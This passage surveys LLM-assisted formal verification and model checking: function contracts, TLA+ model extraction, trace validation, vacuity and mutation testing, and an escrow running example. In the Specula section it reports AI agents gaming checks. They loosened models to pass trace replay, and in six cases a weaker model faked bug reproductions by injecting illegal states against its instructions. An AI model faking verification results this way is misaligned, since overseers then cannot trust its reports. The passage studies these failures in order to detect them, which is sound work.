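The Solidity tools generate a model from a contract's source, so a developer only has to supply the rules. But language models also write operating systems, compilers and payment software with hundreds or thousands of functions. This code comes without a model or any stated preconditions for its functions. Bounded model checkers can read C and Rust directly, but they can rarely check a program of this size in one query.

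A developer can check the code itself in small pieces, or have an LLM write a simpler model of the code and check that. The second approach creates a model-code gap, which is any difference between the model the checker searches and the program that runs.

### Checking the code one function at a time

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the code itself. In its system, BMC-Agent, Claude agents prepare the work for a bounded model checker, usually CBMC. The agents write a contract for every function, consisting of a precondition, which must hold when the function is called, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns.

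Sun and colleagues explain the method with `read_u32`, a small function adapted from VibeOS, an operating system written in C with a lot of help from LLMs. The function reads four bytes from a memory address without checking that four bytes are there. They find this pattern repeatedly in LLM-written code: a function omits a check, and the program works because every existing caller happens to pass valid data. BMC-Agent deals with the function in five steps:

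1. **Infer.** An agent reads the function and some of the code that calls it, and proposes a precondition: the address is not null.
2. **Check.** CBMC assumes the precondition and searches for a violation. It returns a counterexample in which the address is not null but fewer than four bytes are readable.
3. **Validate.** BMC-Agent tests whether the real program could produce this situation. No caller in the program does.
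4. **Refine.** An agent tightens the precondition to "four bytes are readable at this address", and a solver confirms that the known callers always meet it.
5. **Recheck.** CBMC finds no violation under the new function contract.

When CBMC later checks a function that calls `read_u32`, it uses a stub that may return any value the postcondition allows, instead of analysing `read_u32` again. This keeps each query small, but a result for one function carries over to the whole program only if every call meets the precondition and every function satisfies its contract.

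Sun and colleagues consider validating counterexamples harder than the model checking. BMC-Agent first reruns the counterexample with the real functions in place of the stubs. It then checks, one caller at a time, whether a caller could supply the necessary inputs. Next, an agent writes a program to trigger the fault, and BMC-Agent runs it. Finally, an agent judges whether the situation could arise on a real machine, since a counterexample may depend on an impossible hardware state.

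Refinement is risky because a tight enough precondition removes any counterexample. The faulty escrow is an example, although BMC-Agent doesn't handle Solidity. A tool that checked `confirm` on its own against R3 would find a state in which the order is both shipped and refunded. An agent could then add the precondition "not refunded", and `confirm` would pass with its line still missing.

BMC-Agent guards against this by accepting a new precondition only if no known caller violates it. On VibeOS, this check rejected 95 proposals in 611 rounds of refinement. It wouldn't help with the escrow, though, because buyers call `confirm` from outside and no function in the escrow calls it, so there would be no callers to check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that checking the callers inside a program doesn't establish what outside callers will do. An inferred precondition on a public function is therefore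 an assumption that any caller can violate.

### Bugs in VibeOS and in Linux drivers

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS. CBMC produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, many of them duplicates. After merging and validation, 43 candidate bugs remained, and a manual review of the source code confirmed 21 of them. The run took 14.1 hours and cost about $0.15 per function, an estimate based on the 43% of agent calls with cost records.

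They compared these results with those of FM-Agent, an earlier system that also infers what each function should do from how its callers use it. FM-Agent then has an LLM reason about whether the code complies, without a solver. It reported 120 candidates, and the review confirmed 20.

| Type of bug | Confirmed, BMC-Agent | Confirmed, FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number ranges and overflow | 13 | 11 |
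| Memory bounds and pointers | 7 | 2 |
| API contracts and ordering | 0 | 6 |
| Packet and file formats | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the closest to process rules. It includes a function that reports success after part of a sound transmission has failed, and cases where code validates something only after the unsafe operation. BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs of this type. Overall, FM-Agent found bugs in 16 functions where BMC-Agent confirmed none, so the lack of a report from BMC-Agent is weak evidence that a function is correct.

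The zero probably reflects a lack of rules more than a limit of bounded model checking. CBMC has built-in checks for overflow and invalid memory access, but somebody has to write down that one step must precede another. Such rules were already written for the 29 Linux driver programs in Sun and colleagues' second experiment, which came from the SV-COMP benchmarks. Each program has a marked error location that it can reach. BMC-Agent found a path to that location in 18 programs, including all ten that CBMC found on its own. CPAchecker found 13. The gain came from breaking up large programs. On 27 tasks from an Amazon library that CBMC could already handle whole, BMC-Agent with CBMC did exactly as well as CBMC alone.

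BMC-Agent has also found ordering mistakes in Linux. By 23 November 2026, kernel maintainers had merged 14 fixes based on its findings. Six of them correct drivers that switched off clocks or released other resources even after failing to suspend the controller.

These results depend heavily on the agents' judgement. In a test on 47 VibeOS functions, BMC-Agent found only one of the 11 confirmed bugs when it ran without the final judgement of realism, which also guides refinement. It found two when it used fixed settings instead of letting an agent choose them for each function.

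If CBMC finds no violation, BMC-Agent records the function as "verified clean". This is a bounded result, meaning only that the selected checks hold for the inferred function contract within the chosen number of loop passes. BMC-Agent avoids one kind of vacuous result by counting a function as inconclusive if CBMC reports success without having checked any condition.

### Proofs for compiled libraries

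Full proofs about existing code used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

Fuzz tests are small programs that pass arbitrary input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of them exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Each proof covers every input under 64 MB, more than a fuzzer could ever try, but larger inputs remain unproven. The proofs also rely on a model of the RISC-V processor and Linux, so a small model-code gap remains between that model and a real machine.

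An escrow that pays out twice doesn't crash, so a proof of this kind wouldn't normally detect the fault. But the proofs do cover failed assertions, so in principle they could cover R3 if a developer wrote it as an assertion. The developer's test program would read a list of calls from its input, carry them out on one order, and assert R3 after each. At one byte per call, an input under 64 MB can encode more than 60 million calls, so the proof would cover every sequence up to that length.

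### Extracting a model with Specula

Many ordering faults depend on several threads or computers acting at once, and these are hard to find one function at a time. Engineers often study such systems with TLA+, a language for writing models. A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values and a set of actions that change them, and the model checker TLC searches the states that the actions can reach. The faulty escrow's `confirm` would look like this:

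```tla
Confirm ==
    /\ shipped
    /\ ~released
    /\ released' = TRUE
    /\ UNCHANGED <<paid, shipped, refunded>>
```

The action can happen only when the first two conditions hold. The third sets the new value of `released`, and the last leaves the other flags unchanged.

Writing such a model for a real system used to take months. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of coding agents that does it in a few hours. The agents read the code, its documentation and past bug reports, and write down invariants that the code should satisfy. They then write a TLA+ model that includes only the behaviour relevant to those invariants. For a concurrent hash map, for instance, the model tracks every slot in the table but omits the hash function.

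The full model usually has too many states to search, so Specula derives smaller ones for particular scenarios. It might disable crashes, or replace a whole leader election with a single step. Cheng and colleagues argue that any violation in a smaller model also exists in the full one. But a smaller model can miss some violations. If it disables crashes, for example, it won't reveal a bug that occurs only after a crash.

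When TLC finds a violation, an agent tries to make the real system follow the same steps, for example by adding delays so that two threads act in the right order. Specula reports a bug only after this succeeds.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and parts of the GCC compiler collection, and 207 of the bugs were new. The researchers reported 89 of them, and developers confirmed 68. Agents noticed some bugs while reading and modelling the code, but 200 came from model checking. TLC found 187 of those by breadth-first search, with a median counterexample length of 9 steps. Checking one system cost between $19 and $168.

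Several of the bugs break process rules. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one component reported that it had recovered from a restart although something it depended on was not yet ready. In GCC's library for parallel programs, threads could wait for each other forever because one way of waking a thread omitted a step, a fault that had been there for at least five years. Cheng and colleagues classify more than 99% of Specula's invariants as safety properties. They check liveness mostly by looking for states in which the system can do nothing more.

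### Trace validation

A model written by an LLM may not match the code. Specula looks for differences by trace validation, which checks whether the model can reproduce recorded runs of the real program:

1. For each action in the model, an agent identifies the corresponding place in the code and the variables to record there.
2. The agent inserts recording instructions at these places and runs the system. Each run produces a trace of events, with the recorded state after each event.
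3. TLC replays the trace in the model, one event at a time. At each event, the model must allow the action and arrive at the recorded state.
4. If the model can't follow the trace, an agent repairs the model or the recording instructions, and the replay starts again.

An agent can easily cheat in step 4 by loosening the model's conditions, because a model that allows every action at any time can follow any trace. Cheng and colleagues call this overfitting and give an example from Kudu-Raft, an implementation of the Raft protocol, which keeps identical logs on several servers. To make a trace replay, an agent changed the model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log when it received new entries. The trace then passed, but in the changed model a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already committed, which the real code doesn't allow.

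Specula catches such repairs by also checking the model against the protocol's invariants. Here TLC found a state in which two servers disagreed about a committed entry. The correct repair overwrites entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

Agents often make these mistakes. Specula had to repair its model for every one of the 48 systems, and its recording instructions for 33 of them. Even after these repairs, only 47.5% of the violations that agents tried to reproduce were real bugs. Almost all the others came from errors in the models or the invariants, so without the reproduction step about half of Specula's reports would have been false alarms.

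The reproduction step is only as trustworthy as the agent that carries it out. When Cheng and colleagues used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached that step. In six cases, the agent faked a successful reproduction by writing an illegal state directly into the running system, which its instructions forbade. They saw no such cheating with Claude Opus 4.8, their default model.

### What replayed traces leave unchecked

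A model can be wrong in two directions. It may allow something that the code forbids, like the overfitted model of Kudu-Raft, or it may forbid something that the code allows. Suppose an agent models the escrow and validates the model on the three complete traces that the process permits:

| Code | Mistake in the model | Replay of the three traces | R3 in the model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
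| correct escrow | `Confirm` lacks the condition `~refunded` | passes | fails | false alarm, which a run of the real code exposes |
| faulty escrow | `Confirm` has the condition `~refunded` | passes | holds | the double payout stays hidden |

The mistake in the second row is plausible. An LLM trained on descriptions of many escrows may add the condition because escrows normally have it. Cheng and colleagues report that agents fall back on TLA+ models from their training data and on textbook versions of well-known protocols.

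Trace validation would expose this mistake only if a recorded trace contained a successful `confirm` after a refund, which is the same four-call trace that the tests lacked. The model checker searches every state of the model, but the evidence that the model matches the code comes from a sample of runs, so the result still depends on sampling, as testing does. Checking more invariants wouldn't expose the mistake either, because a model that forbids too much satisfies them more easily.

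Specula partly protects against this by requiring its agents to derive each condition from specific lines of code. That makes an invented condition less likely, but the protection depends on an LLM reading the code correctly. Cheng and colleagues write in their introduction that conformance checking eliminates model-code gaps. In their discussion, they are more cautious and concede that a model can "remain inconsistent with the implementation in ways we did not catch", and that this can hide a bug.

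A bug report from Specula is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result. Each reported bug is backed by a run of the real system, so it stands even if the checked model contains a mistake. The reliability of a clean result depends on the LLM. On five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8 and only 10 of those with Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it found none, so a developer using only Haiku would have seen clean results for all five systems.

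### Measuring how well the models fit

*SysMoBench* (2025) is a benchmark for LLM-written models of eleven real systems. It scores each model on whether it has valid syntax, runs, conforms to traces of the real system, and satisfies invariants that people have verified. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), the benchmark's main finding is that the models fail on conformance rather than syntax.

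Cheng and colleagues applied the benchmark's measures to the five systems on which they had compared language models:

| Agent | Runs | Conforms to traces | Satisfies invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| the same, with TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% |

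Standard TLA+ tools made little difference, which suggests that the agents' main problem isn't a lack of knowledge about TLA+. Repeatedly comparing the model with the running system helped far more. However, the perfect conformance score is less impressive than it looks, because Specula repairs its models until they can follow recorded traces, and the benchmark then tests them on recorded traces. A model can score 100% by following every trace in the benchmark and still behave differently from the code.

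### A restaurant's payment software

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) gives a closer parallel to the escrow. Claude models wrote the payment software for Dubray's restaurant. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it polls the payment company for updates every two seconds.

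Claude agents also built a TLA+ model of this process, citing the lines of code behind each step. One of its rules is that no charge gets lost. If a card payment has succeeded but the register shows the sale as declined or cancelled, the software must at least have saved a record it can use to recover the payment.

The model has at most 103 reachable states before the fixes, and TLC searched them all in under a second. All the rules held when the model allowed only the failures that the programmers had planned for. When Dubray allowed five further kinds of failure, one at a time, each broke a rule within six to nine steps. The audit found seven gaps in total, counting problems that turned up during modelling and testing. In the most serious one, a member of staff cancels a sale while the request to create the charge is still on its way. There is no charge to cancel yet, so it later appears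 on the terminal, and the customer can pay for a sale that the register shows as cancelled.

Dubray reproduced three of the gaps by running the unmodified code. In two of these runs, the software recorded a $16.80 payment for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. TLC also checked the patch and found a new bookkeeping error in it, which a second patch corrected.

To test the model of the register, Dubray recorded 101 steps of the real code, each with the state before and after. A hand-written version of the model's rules reproduced all of them. Deliberately damaged versions of the rules show how much this test depends on which runs are recorded. One of the software's rules treats a payment for less than the full amount as declined, and a model without this rule failed on three of the 101 steps. An earlier set of 75 steps contained only one that could reveal the omission, and without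 that step the faulty model would have passed.

There was no such test for the other half of the model, which describes the payment company, the customers and the staff. The recorded runs used an emulator in place of the real payment company. It came from the same code repository and was written with the same understanding of the company's interface. When Dubray sent a single duplicate request to the company's own test server, the reply had a different format from the one that both the software and the emulator used, so the routine for recovering from duplicate requests could never run. Dubray calls this a correlated oracle, because the code and the standard for judging it contained the same mistake. More traces from the emulator would not have revealed it.

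The risk is greatest when one LLM writes the program, the tests and the model. For the escrow, an LLM that wrongly assumed every transfer succeeds could build that assumption into the contract, a simulated buyer and the TLA+ model, and comparing them would not reveal the error. A few runs against the real outside system can reveal more than many against a simulated one.

### Running the model's traces on the code

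Traces can also go from the model to the code. This makes missing checks easier to find, because the model can produce calls that ought to fail. *Accessible Smart Contracts Verification* (Corazza, Gavran and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for Rust smart contracts. Starting from code is still unusual. Of the 34 studies in their review, Newcomb and Ochoa list seven that use LLMs to write models for model checking, and all seven start from an English description or a diagram.

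To rely on the LLM as little as possible, Corazza and colleagues use a conventional program to translate the contract's stored data and function signatures into Quint, a modelling language based on the same logic as TLA+. GPT-4o then fills in the functions one at a time. For each function, it gets the Rust code, an English description and two examples of inputs with the correct outputs. If the result doesn't run or contradicts an example, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again.

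They tested this on 23 functions from five hacking-competition contracts, with five runs per function. These 115 attempts needed only 43 rounds of repair, 30 of them for a single contract. On three further examples that GPT-4o hadn't seen, that contract's functions were right between 73% and 100% of the time. In a separate trial on a real contract from an earlier audit, the generated model was good enough to reveal a fault that let a group act without permission, which the auditors had already found by reading the code.

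A second generated program, the adapter, runs traces from the model on the real contract and compares the results after each step. In one contract, the 14th step of a trace was an attempt to withdraw more than the user had deposited. According to the model, the contract should have refused, but its arithmetic overflowed and the withdrawal went through.

For the faulty escrow, either the model checker or the adapter would catch the error. If the LLM copied the omission into its model, the model checker would find the double payout. If the LLM instead added the missing condition, the code would allow `confirm` after a refund but the model would not, so the adapter would report a difference.

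The second case still requires the right trace. Corazza and colleagues generate as many traces as they can, and say that confidence grows with the number of traces. For a program as small as the escrow, a developer could run a complete W-method suite instead, but for larger programs the match between model and code again depends on a sample.

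## Specifications that are missing, weak or wrong

Even if a model matches the code exactly, a checker can prove only the rules that somebody gives it. A rule can be wrong because it was mistranslated into LTL. A correctly translated rule can still be too weak, and a set of good rules can omit one that the process needs. The best evidence of how often these problems occur with LLM-written code comes from studies of general software that compare tests and proofs on the same tasks.

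### Tests and proofs on 500 real issues

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. A language model reads each issue and writes a patch, and hidden tests check the patch. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) added a formal specification to every issue and measured how Claude Opus 4.8 did with and without it.

These specifications consist of preconditions and postconditions. For an issue in which a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram, the postcondition requires the plot's bounds to contain every point and touch the outermost ones. The proofs are deductive and concern what functions return for each input, so they are relevant to temporal model checking only by analogy. One of the few issues that needed modelling by hand involved a side effect that depends on when Python imports a module.

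Without help, Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues. For each of these patches, an LLM auditor then looked for a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' own patch would pass. It found one for 134 patches, or 32%. (Ma and colleagues give about a quarter because their figure, 26.8 percentage points, is a share of all 500 issues.) Each such test shows a real difference between the two patches, but some of the differences may concern behaviour that the issue did not specify. The auditor may also have missed other faults.

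| What Opus 4.8 had besides the issue | Issues that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| nothing | 85.0% |
| a verifier, with a specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% (average 95.1%) |

The ranges cover three verification systems. A correct specification added ten points, about three of which came from learning where the fix belonged. A specification the model wrote itself added nothing.

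Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English. With these, 97.8% of the patches passed the tests, but excluding those the auditor could distinguish from the developers' patches lowered the success rate by 17.8 points. With formal specifications, requiring a proof as well as passed tests lowered the rate by only 0.9 points. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the auditor searched for differences while the verifier checked a proof. The model could also run the verifier while it worked, which requires a formal specification.

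To find out why self-written specifications don't help, Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications without a patch, and three LLM auditors judged them. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too few of the functions the fix had to change. Only 3.9% accepted faulty versions of the functions they did cover. In process terms, the rules the model wrote were usually correct, but some were missing.

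Good code can also come with a bad specification. When the model wrote both, the specification failed the audit for 92% of the unresolved issues and 51% of the resolved ones.

### How to check a specification

The correct specifications came from a pipeline in which agents could see the developers' patch and the hidden tests. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks:

- The repaired code must verify, and the original faulty code must not.
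- Small deliberate errors in the repaired code should make verification fail.
- The proof must not skip any steps.
- LLM auditors look for correct behaviour that the specification forbids and for incorrect code that it accepts.
- A program compares the verified code with the real patched code on at least 100,000 inputs.

Ma and colleagues name three gaps that these checks can probe but no proof can close. The first is between what people want and what the specification requires. The second is between existing functions and the axioms the proofs assume about them. The third is between the verified code and the Python patch, because each verifier works in its own language. For two of the three systems, the comparison with real code relies on an agent's translation into Python, which they treat as the weakest step.

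The three boundaries correspond to the property, the assumptions and the model, on which every proof about the escrow also depends.

### Accepted proofs that prove little

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a verifier accepts the code but the proof establishes little about it. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. They rebuilt another team's code generator with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark.

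Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the specification. On two other benchmarks, the share with such a postcondition was 2.7% and 2.3%.

The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which has no postcondition. It lists expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The verifier therefore proved little more than that the programs were well formed and would terminate. The evidence that most of the code was right came from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of the programs passed.

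Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without naming anything in the specification, for example "the result is twice the input". The share of programs with a meaningful proof of their results could therefore be higher than 1.9%, but no higher than 5.3%, the share with any postcondition. They also tested only one family of models and didn't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's ability.

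Their code generator rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures. If the task is to return the largest number in a list and the specification requires only a result of at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification. But errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test program or the tests could also cause such failures, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these causes.

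The remaining 1,316 programs on the second benchmark passed verification and the tests. Only 535 of them (41%) also passed a set of checks on whether their preconditions and postconditions fitted the task.

A good specification doesn't fully prevent vacuous proofs either. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel et al., 2026) gave LLM agents fixed, human-written specifications for distributed databases and asked for code with a proof. Without a final audit, only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof, while nine left something unproved and five ended in vacuous proofs. With the audit, an ordinary script that uses no LLM, 20 of 21 runs succeeded.

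*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs write TLA+ models from English descriptions. The benchmark gives the model checker TLC the names of the properties to check, but the LLM writes their definitions. TLC accepted 10.0% of the models. The rate fell to 1.7% when the system also had to leave its initial state and the property had to be non-trivial. About five in six of the accepted models had therefore not been shown to satisfy anything substantive, though some may be sound, because the stricter screen can assess only safety invariants.

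### An escrow that obeys every rule

One missing character can produce such a result in the escrow. Suppose an LLM begins `pay` with `require(paid)` when it should have written `require(!paid)`. Nobody can pay, because nobody has paid yet. The other three functions need an earlier payment or shipment, so every call to the contract reverts forever. All three rules hold:

| Rule | Why it holds |
|---|---|
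| R1: no shipping before payment | nobody can ship |
| R2: after payment, eventual release or refund | nobody can pay |
| R3: never both released and refunded | the contract never releases or refunds anything |

Stricter rules of the same kind wouldn't help. The contract also obeys the whole DCR graph, because most of its relations only forbid events, and the graph's one response relation applies only after a payment.

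The developer needs a property that requires something to be possible. The CTL formula AG(¬refunded → EF released) means that release remains possible until a refund. It holds for the correct escrow and fails here in the first state. The weaker AG EF(released ∨ refunded) would also fail here, but it would hold for a contract that allows only payments and refunds, in which no sale could be completed.

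An ordinary test of `pay`, `ship`, `confirm` exposes this fault at its first call. Developers who rely on a model checker alone can miss faults that a simple test would quickly find.

### Vacuity detection

A property can hold for a trivial reason, and model checkers can check for this automatically. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold. When that part occurs only once, it is enough to test one replacement, either "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.

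| Rule | Replacement | Resulting formula | Contract that always reverts | Correct escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `paid` by false | G ¬shipped | holds | fails after `pay`, `ship` |
| R2 | `released ∨ refunded` by false | G ¬paid | holds | fails after `pay` |
| R3 | `refunded` by true | G ¬released | holds | fails after `pay`, `ship`, `confirm` |

For the contract that always reverts, all three stricter formulas hold, so the checker would report all three original results as vacuous. For the correct escrow, each stricter formula fails, and the counterexample is an execution in which the rule had something to constrain. *LASA* (2025) calls this an interesting witness, and a developer can read it to see whether the rule applies to the right situations. Checking a formula this way takes about one extra model-checking run for each of its parts.

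The idea came from hardware verification at IBM. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reports that Beer and colleagues there found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

LLMs introduce their own faults when they write specifications. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists several found in LLM-written hardware checks, namely conditions that never become true, environments with too many restrictions, and signal names that don't match the design. In Solidity, a similar mismatch would be a rule that checks `isPaid`, a variable no function sets, when the contract uses `paid`.

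The Certora Prover can run similar checks if the developer switches them on. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that calls `deposit` and then `transfer`, sending the same amount of money with each. `deposit` reverts if it receives no money and `transfer` reverts if it receives any, so one of the two calls always fails. The rule passes no matter what the contract does, because no execution reaches its final assertion. The vacuity check reports this.

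This check would probably miss the escrow with the wrong line in `pay`, because the Prover also starts from unreachable states, such as one in which the order is already paid. From that state, the other functions work normally, so a rule such as "after `refund`, `confirm` reverts" still reaches its end.

Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity reports meaningless. If a shop never gives refunds but uses the standard form of R2, the word "refunded" makes no difference to the result, but nothing is wrong.

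Vacuity detection examines only the rules that exist, so it can miss bugs that those rules allow. For example, it would not report the repeated payouts that R3 misses when `confirm` lacks `require(!released)`, because R1, R2 and R3 all hold and none holds vacuously.

A rule can also miss a fault by comparing a faulty value with itself. Suppose `confirm` calculates an amount, sends it to the seller and records it, and a rule requires the amount sent to equal the amount recorded. If the calculation is wrong, `confirm` sends and records the same wrong amount, so the rule holds. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) notes that such a check counts as non-vacuous under the standard definitions, since replacing either side of the comparison would make it fail.

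### Testing the rules by damaging the code

Mutation testing can reveal a missing rule. A tool makes a small change to correct code and runs the checker again. If the changed version, called a mutant, still satisfies every rule, the rules may be too weak.

The correct escrow has ten conditions in its four functions. Deleting them one at a time gives ten mutants:

| Deleted condition | Consequence | R1 to R3 |
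|---|---|---|
| `pay`: not paid | the buyer can pay twice for one order | all hold |
| `ship`: paid | the seller can ship before payment | R1 fails |
| `ship`: not shipped | someone can report the same shipment twice | all hold |
| `ship`: not refunded | the seller can ship a refunded order | all hold |
| `refund`: paid | someone who never paid can collect a refund | all hold |
| `refund`: not released | the buyer can get the price back after the seller receives it | R3 fails |
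| `refund`: not refunded | the buyer can collect the refund repeatedly | all hold |
| `confirm`: shipped | the seller can receive the price before shipping | all hold |
| `confirm`: not released | the seller can receive the price repeatedly | all hold |
| `confirm`: not refunded | the contract can pay out to both parties | R3 fails |

R1, R2 and R3 catch only three of the ten omissions. Of the seven they miss, one lets a shipment be reported twice, which is harmless. The other six are real faults, and four of them let someone take other customers' money. The three rules looked like a sensible description of an escrow, and a developer who proved them might well have stopped checking.

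The fifth row needs the rule that no refund or release may come before payment, ¬(released ∨ refunded) W paid. An earlier section gave this formula as an example of a mistranslation of R2, but the escrow needs it in addition to R2.

The DCR graph is a much better specification than the three rules. Each of the ten conditions corresponds to one relation in the graph, so a checker that used the graph would catch all ten mutants. That works only if the graph comes from the intended process. If an LLM extracts it from the faulty code, the graph will probably lack the constraint that the code is missing.

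Even checking the full graph misses a mutant that deletes the payment line from `confirm`, so that the function sets `released` but sends no payment. Every rule so far refers to calls and flags, so all of them, including the possibility property, would still hold. Catching this fault requires a rule about balances.

Mutation produces no mutant for a line the LLM left out, because a tool can delete only lines that are there. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, and a person has to recognise them. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications. One was for a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common. The method still verified after a change that made it always return an empty list.

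*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) avoids the manual step with a tool that flags a specification as weak only if a mutant satisfies it and gives a different result from the original on a specific input. In one exercise, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies, but for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returns 462.

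If a specification allows exactly one result for each input, the tool instead tries to prove that it does. Silva and colleagues classified the specifications of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 weak. In the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the single-method specifications labelled "strong" were weak. In the smaller benchmark, which people had labelled by hand, 20 of the 218 labels were wrong.

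Process rules can't use the same definition of strength, because a process often should allow several outcomes. For example, after `pay` and `ship`, both `confirm` and `refund` are legitimate. A person therefore has to decide whether a surviving mutant's behaviour is acceptable.

Silva and colleagues also recount a case that resembles the repeated payouts in the table. IronFleet is a distributed system with a machine-checked proof. Its code ensured that each request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicate requests with a small patch, and the system still passed verification.

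It takes less work to try the specification on examples. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM-written specifications accept known correct results and reject wrong ones obtained from mutants. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the HumanEval exercises. Some failures may be due to missing proofs rather than bad specifications, because showing that a specification accepts a result required a formal proof. Even for specifications written by experts, the best model could prove all the correct results for only 30%.

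For process rules, a developer can run the same test without a proof, by listing a few traces that should be forbidden and checking whether the rules reject them. A trace containing only the call `refund`, on an unpaid order, would have shown that R1 to R3 were not enough.

### Specification coverage

Coverage analysis looks for the same weaknesses without running the checker on every mutant. A line of code is covered if some change to it could make verification fail. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, added this analysis to Dafny. When its solver completes a proof, it can list the facts it used, and anything missing from the list is uncovered:

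- An uncovered line of code is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.
- An uncovered assumption is unnecessary.
- An uncovered goal has a vacuous proof.

For the escrow, the proof of R1 uses one of the ten conditions, that `ship` requires payment. The proof of R3 uses two others, that `refund` requires no release and that `confirm` requires no refund. From these two proofs, the analysis finds that the other seven are uncovered, the same seven that survived deletion.

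On four Dafny code bases, the analysis increased total checking time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few difficult proofs. It produced 707 warnings. Most were about unnecessary assumptions or assertions, but 69 came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every proof. Tomb and Joshi consider this contradiction the most significant specification mistake they found.

Coverage can miss gaps, because the solver's list may include facts that the proof didn't need. Neither coverage nor mutation can flag a line that the LLM never wrote. A line may also count as covered when the only rule it has to satisfy is trivial. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark of LLM-written hardware checks, notes that checks can reach good coverage while testing only shallow properties, so it also counts how many inserted bugs they catch.

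### Wrong assumptions about the environment

Every proof about a contract assumes something about the people and systems around it. If the assumptions are too strong, they can hide the fault the rule should catch.

Suppose `refund` and `confirm` both always revert, so that every payment gets stuck. A developer who wants to prove R2 adds the assumption that every buyer who pays eventually confirms. No buyer can confirm, so every execution with a payment breaks the assumption, and the checker ignores it. R2 then holds because only executions without payments remain. The fairness assumption in the earlier proof of R2 is safer because it concerns only available refunds. No refund is ever available here, so that assumption doesn't exclude the executions with stuck payments.

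Assumptions can also be contradictory, which lets a verifier prove any statement. Tomb and Joshi describe a search function specified to return a position strictly between two others. No such position exists when the two are adjacent, and Dafny then proved that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45. A developer can test for this by having the tool try to prove something plainly false. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory.

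A harder case is an assumption that is consistent and reasonable but false. On 18 April 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million, from a KelpDAO bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains. When someone gives up tokens on one chain, a contract on the other releases the same number from its reserve. That contract can't read the first chain, so it relies on outside services, called verifiers, to sign a message that the transfer is real. KelpDAO's bridge required a signature from only one verifier, which belonged to LayerZero Labs, the company behind the messaging system.

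LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes the attack. In March, the attackers tricked one of the company's developers into installing malware. They then altered the servers the verifier used to read the other blockchain, and flooded an outside server with traffic so that the verifier had to rely on the altered ones. The verifier then signed a message about a transfer that had never taken place, and the bridge released the tokens.

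KelpDAO's contracts had been audited, and they ran as written. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, concluded that the failure was in the configuration, and that code audits don't typically examine how a project sets up outside services. A formal proof of the same code would have had the same limit.

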